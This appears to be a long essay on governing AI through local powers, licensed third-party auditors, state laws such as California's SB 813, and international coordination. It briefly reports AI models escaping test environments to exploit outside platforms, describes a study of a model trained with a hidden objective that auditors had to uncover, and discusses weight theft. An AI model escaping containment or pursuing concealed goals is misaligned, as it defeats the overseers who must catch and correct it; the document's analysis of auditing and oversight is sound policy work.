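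Even a moratorium takes legal skill to write. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) examined 348 moratorium texts covering data centres, solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. About 59% did not define what they were restricting, and fewer than one in four contained the detailed findings that courts expect. The paper offers a model ordinance that councils can adapt, an inexpensive form of the help that larger bodies owe smaller ones under subsidiarity. States can also prohibit local moratoria, as Virginia and Pennsylvania do. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, could therefore only require special approval for each new project.

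Siting decisions are therefore split between local and higher authorities, much as decisions about the triage tool were. A town should decide whether it wants the noise and the land use, but a state or regional regulator has to decide who pays for the grid. A state could also guarantee every town a public hearing before approval, which would have helped in Augusta. None of the 41 measures addressed what an AI model may do, and a company that loses a vote in Sunbury can train the same model somewhere else.

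### Who may use a people's data?

Communities can withhold more than land. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to Arizona State University researchers for diabetes research. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry, and the findings about ancestry contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to settle the dispute and returned the blood. Individuals had signed consent forms, but the later research affected the whole tribe, including people who gave no blood.

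Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their members, lands and cultures, whoever collected it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, set out the CARE principles in 2019: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They were a response to FAIR, an earlier set of principles for scientific data, which says that data should be easy to find, open and reuse but doesn't require that the people it describes have a say over its use.

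Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that trained its own speech models, has put authority to control into practice. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days through a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language. By 2024 it was reporting 92% accuracy for its transcription model. It considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. It shares data under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Anyone who wants to use the data must ask, and the use should benefit Māori.

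Most clearly, this approach has prevented the sale of the archive. Lionbridge, an American company that gathers language data for technology firms, tried to obtain Māori speech, and Te Hiku refused. Te Hiku's leaders recalled that schools had once punished Māori children for speaking the language, and did not want foreign companies selling it back to their descendants. They also declined to publish the recordings under an open licence, which would have let a company do the same without paying for the recordings.

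But the licence covers only what Te Hiku holds. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the internet, including nearly 1,400 hours of te reo Māori, more than four times what the competition had gathered. OpenAI did not need Te Hiku's permission. The licence seems to have protected good labelled data, which took effort to make, but did not keep the language out of a large company's model. A court might also find the licence hard to apply, since someone would have to decide what counts as a benefit to Māori.

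Some Māori speakers could reasonably object to the refusal too. Te Hiku serves the tribes of New Zealand's far north, but speakers live all over the country, and someone in Auckland who dictates messages to her phone might prefer that every company had the best recordings. In its favour, Te Hiku asked its contributors for consent, answers to the tribes it serves and offers them working tools, whereas a company would probably have offered the tools without the accountability.

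### Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia's volunteers govern themselves. They write the rules of each language edition, patrol new pages, warn people who break the rules and block those who persist. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American non-profit, is the higher body because it owns the servers and employs the engineers.

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a two-week trial of AI-written summaries at the top of Wikipedia articles for a tenth of mobile readers. A yellow label would have marked the summaries as unverified. Editors objected on a public discussion page that mistakes in them would damage the reputation for accuracy they had spent two decades building, and the Foundation paused the trial almost at once. The Foundation controlled the software but depended on the editors' unpaid work for most of its content.

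Wikipedia's editors have also tightened their own rules on AI. In August 2025 the English edition let administrators delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it showed signs that nobody had reviewed a language model's output, such as references to works that do not exist or leftover phrases addressed to the chatbot's user. In March 2026 editors prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions for light copy-editing and translation.

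The first rule is easier to enforce because anyone can check whether a reference exists. Proving that a model wrote a fluent paragraph with sound references is much harder. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detection tools to wrongly flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. The tools then flagged over 5% of English articles created in August 2024, so roughly one flag in five would be a false alarm. The tools are accurate enough to show a trend but not to accuse an editor, and Wikipedia's advice warns against relying on them.

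A community this large can spare people for the work, but a small one may not. Greenlandic Wikipedia had few active editors who spoke the language, and people who did not speak it had filled it with articles, many of them machine-translated. In 2025 its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, asked for the edition to close, and the committee that oversees Wikipedia's languages agreed. Bad text in a rare language can do lasting harm because developers train language models on Wikipedia, and people may then use those models to write new articles that repeat the errors.

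Wikipedians have much less control over how their work is used outside the site. Their licence lets anyone reuse the text if they credit it and share adaptations on the same terms, and AI companies train on it heavily. The Foundation reported in April 2025 that bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated collection. In October it reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, which it attributed partly to search engines answering questions directly. If fewer people visit, fewer become editors, and the editors have no say in how search engines work.

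### AI localism

Cities have legal powers that volunteers lack. In 2020 Stefaan Verhulst, co-founder of a research centre on governance at New York University, and the sociologist Mona Sloane proposed "AI localism", in which cities and regions make their own rules on AI where national governments have left gaps. City officials can see a system's effects on their streets and consult the people it affects. *AI Federalism* (Jobin, Güttel and colleagues, 2021) adds an argument from the legal literature that a state can try a bad rule and drop it more easily than a nation can.

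Their evidence from Germany is less encouraging. By September 2021, all 16 states had published documents on AI or digital policy, 40 in total, but several repeated the national strategy's language and promoted local industry. Baden-Württemberg wanted an AI "ecosystem" and Bavaria a world-class AI centre. Regions that compete for AI investment may be slow to regulate it, like the officials who court data centres.

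Cities have had more success restricting their own use of AI. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and Amsterdam and Helsinki publish registers of the algorithms they use. A city can enforce such rules because it employs the people who must follow them, though employees can still find ways around them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked other agencies to run face searches for them at least five times since the ban.

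New York City took on the harder task of regulating private employers. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result can publish it and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

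*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) had 155 students search, as job applicants would, for employers' audits of their hiring software and notices about its use. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Nobody can say how many of the others were breaking the law, because some don't use such software and the rest can decide for themselves that theirs isn't covered. New York City's rules cover a tool only if its score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a person. An employer who says that recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight is therefore exempt. A bad audit could also help a rejected candidate sue, so employers who are unsure whether they are covered have good reason not to publish one.

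An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that enforcement was weak as well. The city department in charge had received two complaints in two years. Auditors phoned the city's helpline to make test complaints, and three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

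New York relied on complaints from applicants, who can rarely tell that software rejected them. In Ostrom's terms, the people with a reason to monitor the resource could not see it. The Ohio towns did not have this problem, because data centres are easy to see and developers need a permit to build one. Wikipedia's editors can read every new page, and Te Hiku can refuse to hand over a recording. Each of these communities had something outsiders needed and could see when somebody tried to take it. Where a community had only a rule, as Te Hiku did with audio already on the internet, the rule achieved little.

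New York could gain similar leverage by requiring companies that sell hiring software to register each tool and list the employers that use it. There are far fewer sellers than employers, and the sellers want access to the city's market. The city would then know which employers to inspect without waiting for an applicant to guess which ones use the software. A small town could not force a national supplier to do this, so it would need its state to keep the register.

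## Can private auditors check AI companies if the state licenses them?

New York City's law on hiring software already relies on private auditors, but the city neither licenses them nor defines a passing result. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a scheme that would do both. It starts from the problem that governments can't hire enough experts to write good technical rules for AI, while companies that write their own rules are accountable to no one.

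Under their proposal, a legislature sets the outcome developers must achieve, such as a maximum rate at which a chatbot gives usable help with making a nerve agent. An agency then licenses private regulators that can show their methods would achieve it. Every developer the law covers must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulator writes the detailed rules, tests the models and inspects the company. The agency checks the regulators' results and can revoke the licence of a lax regulator, whose clients then have to find another one.

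The state would still decide how much danger is acceptable, but hand over the work it does badly. That fits subsidiarity fairly well, although a private regulator isn't a lower body in Pius XI's sense, since it has no members who govern themselves through it. Its only claim to authority is its ability. Hadfield and Clark's precedent is the regulation of legal services in England and Wales, where the board that Clementi proposed oversees several front-line regulators. The collapse of the law firm Axiom Ince shows that a regulator can fail to protect clients even when a board oversees it.

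### Ball's bargain

Two years later, Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed a version that developers could choose whether to join. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggested that government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits for harm, when a customer's misuse caused the harm. If a fraudster used a certified company's model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the company.

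Ball would have the private bodies oversee the whole company, because developers now change their models almost weekly and a certificate for one model would soon be out of date. To keep the bodies from competing to be lenient, he would let the government revoke a careless body's authorisation. This would also end its clients' protection, so developers would have reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation.

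In *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that nobody yet knows how to govern AI, so whoever writes the rules will need to change them often. He thinks citizens rightly want governments to change rules slowly, because governments can imprison people. Private bodies can't, so they are freer to experiment. He admits that private governance means trusting the AI field to help govern itself, and calls this a risk worth taking.

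The pensioner bears much of that risk. A lawsuit costs a developer money only after someone gets hurt, but it needs no inspector and works even when every expert has missed the danger. Ball's proposal gives certified developers some protection from lawsuits, which benefits her only if the certifier prevents more harm than the lost threat of suing would have. Developers that expect the most lawsuits may have the most to gain from this protection and so be the most likely to seek certification, just as dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care.

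### What became law in 2026

California's SB 813 originally resembled Ball's plan. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2025 version would have had private bodies certify developers for the state. Certified developers would have had an affirmative defence, which can defeat a legal claim, in lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the harm came from intentional misconduct.

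The enacted law does not include that defence. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a system has been audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can tell the jury about its audit and still lose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators dated 1 July, lists that wording among the amendments.

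The same analysis describes a seven-member commission that would have set two levels of safety standard. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. The final law has no commission and gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations and procedures for suspending or removing them. These organizations are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

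SB 813 doesn't require the agency to say how safe a model must be, which is the first step of Hadfield and Clark's plan. Applicants to become verifiers propose their own tests and measurements, and developers don't have to hire a verifier. Verifiers must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at the companies they checked.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone selling audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law must be on a public registry, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators loosened one of these rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job, but only during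 the audit.

Illinois went further by making annual outside audits compulsory for major frontier developers, under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Assembly committee's analysis, written before the signing, puts the threshold at $500 million in yearly revenue. Auditors can see whatever material they reasonably need. They must report any noncompliance with the law and assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The state's attorney general can read the reports, and the developer must publish a summary.

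In Illinois, each developer writes the safety framework it must follow, so a company with strict promises could fail its audit while one with vague or trivial promises passes.

Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills, expects the study to lead to a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

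| Law | Who sets the standard | Must developers take part? | What a developer gains | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State criteria for verifiers, which propose their own tests | No | An audit to cite in court, but no immunity | In force January 2027, state criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The legislature, for auditors' conduct | No, but auditors must register | Some assurance about the auditor | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |
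| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature, with a safety framework that each developer writes | Yes, if large | A signed report on its compliance | Signed July 2026, audits every year |
| Virginia HB 797 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Possible bill in early 2027 |

One of two proposals that come closer to the original scheme is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have a federal centre license verifiers, discipline them and refer problems to the attorney general. Every large frontier developer would have to retain a verifier twice a year. There is a separate dispute over whether such a law should also override state laws.

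California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released the other proposal on 18 November, after a series of incidents in which AI models got out of test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent verification during training, development and deployment. The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the report, which restores the step that SB 813 lacks. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

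### Who picks the auditor, and who pays?

In Illinois the developer hires its auditor. SB 813 expressly lets a verifier charge the developer market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this protection may not be enough.

Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this for about half of 473 plants, picked at random. The researchers assigned these plants auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at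 some of these plants, and in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles when 59% did, and suspiciously many of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a moderate drop, and the worst polluters cut most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful only under the new one, so the old results came from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest people.

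The researchers changed several things at once, so the effects of random assignment and repeat measurements can't be separated. But under the old system, everyone knew that the factory could hire a different auditor the next year, which gave auditors a reason to please it even without a contract linking their fee to the result.

Licensing is meant to counter that pressure, because a verifier that hides a problem could lose its licence and therefore all its clients. The threat is stronger when the verifier has more clients. Suppose a verifier has five clients of equal value and would lose one of them by reporting a serious fault there. Hiding the fault is then more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above one in five. With ten clients, the threshold falls to one in ten. A verifier with a single client would gain by hiding the fault even if exposure were nearly certain, because reporting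 it would lose that client anyway. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so their verifiers would have few clients each. If the agency assigned the work, a verifier would not lose a client by reporting a fault, and the temptation to hide it would mostly disappear.

Anthropic's framework for regulating advanced AI, published in June 2026 and quoted by the Assembly committee, goes some way towards this idea. It suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. An agency could collect a levy from developers and assign verifiers itself. Ball, who wants several methods to compete, could fairly object that a single buyer would soon impose one. Verifiers could still compete for the agency's work, but they would have to please officials instead of developers.

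Paying verifiers for each fault they find isn't clearly better either. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) used a game-theoretic model of a regulatory market and found that this discourages innovation, because developers learn how hard the regulators are looking and behave only as well as they need to. Paying regulators steadily, and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught, worked better in the model. The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked similarly, and were possible because a second engineer can measure the same chimney.

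### What changed after Enron

Big American accounting firms used to review each other's work, under a programme the profession had run since the late 1970s. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it, including consulting. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Within weeks, Deloitte finished its review of Andersen and gave the firm a favourable opinion.

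In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress replaced peer review of listed companies' auditors with oversight by a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine auditors or bar them from auditing listed companies. At most two of its five members may be accountants. Companies still pay their auditors, but directors independent of management must choose them, and auditors may no longer sell their clients most kinds of consulting.

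Studies mostly find that audits improved. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, including auditors in countries that kept American inspectors out. Those the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reform, and that they had tended to do worse work than those that stayed.

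However, the public may have learned less about individual firms. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that firms gained or lost clients according to their peer reviews but not the new inspection reports. The board gives no overall grade, and by law it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The nuclear operators' institute made a similar choice when it stopped circulating its reports.

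Public inspection hasn't fixed the weaknesses of financial auditors. In 2023, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits examined, though the inspectors deliberately pick risky ones. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty partly because it had obtained the board's secret list of planned inspections through former board staff it had hired. A rule like the one California's legislators loosened might have made that harder, although the staff in this case moved from the overseer to a firm it inspected.

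The Transparency Coalition is reassured that one scandal destroyed Andersen. But the firm's collapse left only four big accounting firms, which made it harder to risk losing another. In 2005, prosecutors settled with KPMG for $456 million over its sale of fraudulent tax shelters instead of putting the firm on trial, partly because they feared it would collapse too. An AI agency with three licensed verifiers, each halfway through checking a major developer, would find it just as hard to revoke a licence. It would probably need smaller penalties that it was willing to use.

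### What the auditor is allowed to see and say

An honest auditor can still miss a fault if it lacks the necessary access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed.

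Anthropic's framework for regulating AI would set by law what an evaluator can see. Developers would have to show the evaluator their latest risk report without redactions, let it use their most capable models, and give reasonable answers to its questions about risks and safeguards. The evaluator would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with any of the report's main claims. But access to a model need not include its parameters or training data, so the evaluator could still be in the same position as the fourth team.

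Developers have fair reasons to keep some evidence from the public, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers and details of its training could help competitors. Readers then have to take the evaluator's word for its conclusions. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would publish a judgement on whether a company's redactions were justified, and could publish their concerns as long as they left out confidential information. SB 813 lets verifiers remove trade secrets and security details from their annual reports, but they must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A public agency could also read the evidence itself, as the Illinois attorney general can read audit reports.

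Where no law requires an audit, a company can let an evaluator in one year and refuse the next, so an evaluator that needs future access has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the safety group Redwood Research writes that Redwood mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, though being cut off would be "a bummer". Redwood is therefore freer to criticise developers, but an outsider that depends less on access will usually see less too.

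Auditors also learn from staff, who may know of problems that no test has found. A company needs to control which employees share which secrets, but if it alone decides which conversations with an evaluator are proper, it controls part of the evaluation. Employees who see it dismiss a colleague over such a conversation may keep quiet, even if the dismissal was justified. California's 2025 whistleblower law doesn't obviously help, because it protects reports to the authorities and a verifier is a private body. The federal draft is better because it would require developers to give licensed verifiers timely access to staff and unredacted records, so an engineer who answered a verifier's questions would be helping the company obey the law.

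### Can anyone audit a general-purpose model yet?

Business groups argued in a 2025 letter, which the Assembly committee quotes, that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed procedures, few resources and no rules to discipline auditors. Legislators had by then put audit requirements into several California bills, but later versions of at least four bills dropped them. The objection was fair, and SB 813 and AB 1405 address part of it by setting up the profession's rules before requiring anyone to hire its members. TechNet, a trade association, then complained that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar schemes and that developers would face conflicting definitions of good practice.

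Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards in September. Johnson says the main problems California has faced are conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology.

The second problem looks harder to solve through legislation. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and notice things a company misses. But assessors would need tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, some way to foresee how people will use or misuse a system, and more agreement on which risks matter, and the group regards all of these as unsolved. Accountants can check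 a bank balance and engineers can measure a chimney's emissions directly. A verifier that finds no dangerous behaviour in a model may have found a safe model or used the wrong tests, and a second verifier using the same tests would make the same mistake.

An agency could still test the verifiers, as Anthropic's researchers tested their four teams. It could give each applicant a model with a planted fault and license only those that found it. This would work for known kinds of fault, but the agency would need new faults each year because verifiers would learn the old ones. It would also need engineers who can plant faults that good verifiers don't find at once. Governments find such people hardest to hire, but an agency would need far fewer of them to test a few verifiers than to inspect every developer itself.

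## What goes wrong when oversight of the most capable models is divided?

A state can license excellent verifiers and still have no say over a model that a developer releases from another country. How much this matters depends on whether each authority can permit a release on its own or all of them must approve it. In the first case, a developer needs only one authority to agree, while in the second, any one of them can block the release.

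### Ten exits or three reviewers

Suppose a developer could release a dangerous model from any of ten countries, and each country's regulator would stop it 95% of the time. If the regulators' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten stop it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the model is released about 40% of the time. One regulator of the same quality covering all ten countries would fail only 5% of the time. To match it, each of the ten would have to stop 99.5% of dangerous releases, making about a tenth as many mistakes.

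This is the worst case, because it assumes that somebody looks for a weakness in every regulator. That is realistic for a thief seeking the worst-guarded copy of a model, but less so for a large company whose staff, chips and customers are mostly in one country. The regulators' mistakes may also overlap. If all ten ran the same test, and it missed the same models everywhere, all ten would succeed 95% of the time, the same rate as a single regulator.

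Suppose a model can be released in only one way, and any of three reviewers can block it. Each reviewer catches 80% of dangers. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same danger 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 5% for a single reviewer who catches 95%. But the three also block more safe models. If each wrongly rejects one safe model in ten, together they reject 27%.

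The 0.8% depends on the reviewers failing for different reasons. Suppose instead that all three miss some of the same dangers, perhaps because they bought the same tests, while each still catches 80% of dangers overall.

| Dangers invisible to all three | Dangers that get past all three |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| 2% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% |

If three reviewers use the same tests, and those tests cannot detect 10% of dangers, a reviewer who catches 80% of all dangers catches eight-ninths of the detectable ones. If each does so independently, the three together miss 10.1% of all dangers, nearly all of them dangers the tests cannot detect. A fourth reviewer with the same tests would hardly change that total. Replacing one of the three with someone who also catches 80%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the others', would cut it to 2.2%.

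In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people working separately make unrelated mistakes. They had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict, partly because some cases were hard for everybody. AI models may share even more of their mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Three reviewers who leave their testing to AI models may therefore catch few more problems than one would. Reviewers with separate staff can also miss the same problem, as the nuclear industry's institute and the federal regulator did when acid was eating through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

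### Mistakes that cross borders

A hospital that installs a bad triage tool mostly harms its own patients, but when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, people everywhere can download them, including in countries whose governments would have refused permission. If each country oversees its own developers, one government's permission is enough to expose all the others. Several countries already have developers who publish weights, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a matter of months.

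If American regulators kept a dangerous capability out of every American release, a Chinese developer might publish something comparable before long unless Chinese regulators stopped it too. A restriction in one country therefore mostly delays the capability's release. Governments may have slightly more time than the gap between American and Chinese releases suggests, because developers test new models before the public can use them.

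Theft has the same effect as publication if the thief shares the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They thought no company could yet protect its weights against the most capable states, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Pius XI wanted a larger body to step in when the closest one could not cope alone, and the developer is in that position here. The people who would suffer from a theft cannot check whether the developer has accepted the help.

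Software weaknesses also cross borders, because organisations all over the world run the same programs. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that a joint intelligence statement in June 2026 warned of serious AI-driven attacks: "The timeline is not years, it is months". In August, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a letter predicting more attacks, and more complicated ones. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), OpenAI admitted the same week that it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The letter also argued that AI was helping defenders repair weaknesses that had built up for years. That is a reason to make such models widely available, and a regulator who blocks a release because it could help attackers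 also keeps it from defenders.

Biological capability is harder to use for defence, and a pathogen would spread across borders. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company made that decision under its own policy, and another developer with the same evidence could have decided differently. Either way, people in other countries would have borne part of the risk.

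### A discovery that nobody could publish

On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws are mathematical, so users will have to move to different methods. The newer post-quantum standards rest on other mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

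Anthropic had been far more open a few months earlier. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so Anthropic could publish the work for any cryptographer to check.

In December only a small group could check the warning. A bank in Jakarta or a hospital in Nairobi had to take it on trust. Under subsidiarity, a higher body must justify itself to the lower ones, but here the evidence that would justify it would also help attackers. Central handling was probably right in this case, but the same secrecy would protect a government or a company that had made a mistake.

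The secret may not last long. Two companies reached such results separately within a few months, and their statement notes that labs outside the United States are also doing research. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies are moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and support the government's call for everyone to hurry.

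Much of that work falls to lower-level bodies. Every bank, ministry and hospital has to find out which of its systems use the old methods and replace them, and a small hospital may have nobody who knows which ones do. The handful of people who could decide what to publish cannot do this work for them.

### One world body or a network?

The debate over a world body for AI is older than these dangers. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of trade, climate and arms treaties.

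One argument for a central body was that it would have more political power. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with the World Trade Organization. The treaties have no central body, and they have sometimes worked against each other. From 1987 the agreement that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to correct this. A single body is also cheaper to run and to attend, which matters most to poor countries and charities that cannot send delegates to every meeting.

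The main argument against a central body was that it would be slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. Strict rules can also keep powerful countries out. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Once established, a central body may be brittle, because it is hard to change and its failure affects everything it covers, whereas a divided system fails completely only if all its parts fail together.

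Other considerations could favour either centralised or divided oversight. Countries that can choose between forums often pick the one that suits them, as rich countries did when they moved intellectual property disputes to another organisation despite poorer countries' protests. But campaigners against landmines got their treaty by leaving a stalled forum. Separate bodies sometimes coordinate without anyone in charge, though in trade this took decades. Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of a central body matters more than centralisation itself, and that a badly designed one could be worse than none. For now, they recommended monitoring whether the separate institutions contradicted each other and whether anyone filled the gaps.

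Waiting was reasonable advice in 2020, but it is less convincing for decisions that cross borders. The parts of a scattered system do not all fail together, which helps when the remaining parts can still protect everybody, as when three reviewers check the same release. But if a model can be released from any of ten jurisdictions, good regulators in nine of them cannot make up for a bad one in the tenth.

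In September 2026 Alexander Stubb, president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, prime minister of Norway, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, report serious incidents to each other and make expertise available in every region. They also asked United Nations members to consider founding an international body that would write standards, make it possible to check whether developers meet them, and call governments together once models reach certain levels of capability.

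Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. The United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the strongest models, were not among them. The proposed institution would also have no power to stop a release. It could call a meeting, which might still be very useful if the governments that host the developers attended.

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) supports the testing but doubts the need for the institution. He argues that the real shortage is of people outside the companies who can test a frontier model, so governments depend on the firms they regulate for evidence about those firms. He would build that ability in many countries and connect it, following the example of the internet, which no single organisation runs. After a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted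 much of the internet in 1988, many companies, universities and governments set up teams to handle such incidents, and in 1990 the teams formed a forum to exchange what they learned.

An additional evaluator helps less if she has the same blind spots as the others, which supports his argument. A researcher in Nairobi, he writes, may notice risks involving language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses, so she adds more than another Californian running the same tests. He also wants methods to be comparable, so that somebody in London can repeat a test from Singapore. That should spread good methods, but it may also spread their blind spots if every institute ends up running the same benchmark.

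Komaitis's analogy with the internet is weaker on enforcement. Networks had a strong reason to follow the internet's shared protocols because they could not exchange data with other networks without them, but a developer that ignores an institute's findings can still sell its model. The internet's incident teams also mostly responded to attacks that had already happened, and responding after somebody has published dangerous weights is too late. He accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. The institutes he describes look well suited to finding dangers, but a government with authority over the developer would have to act on what they find.

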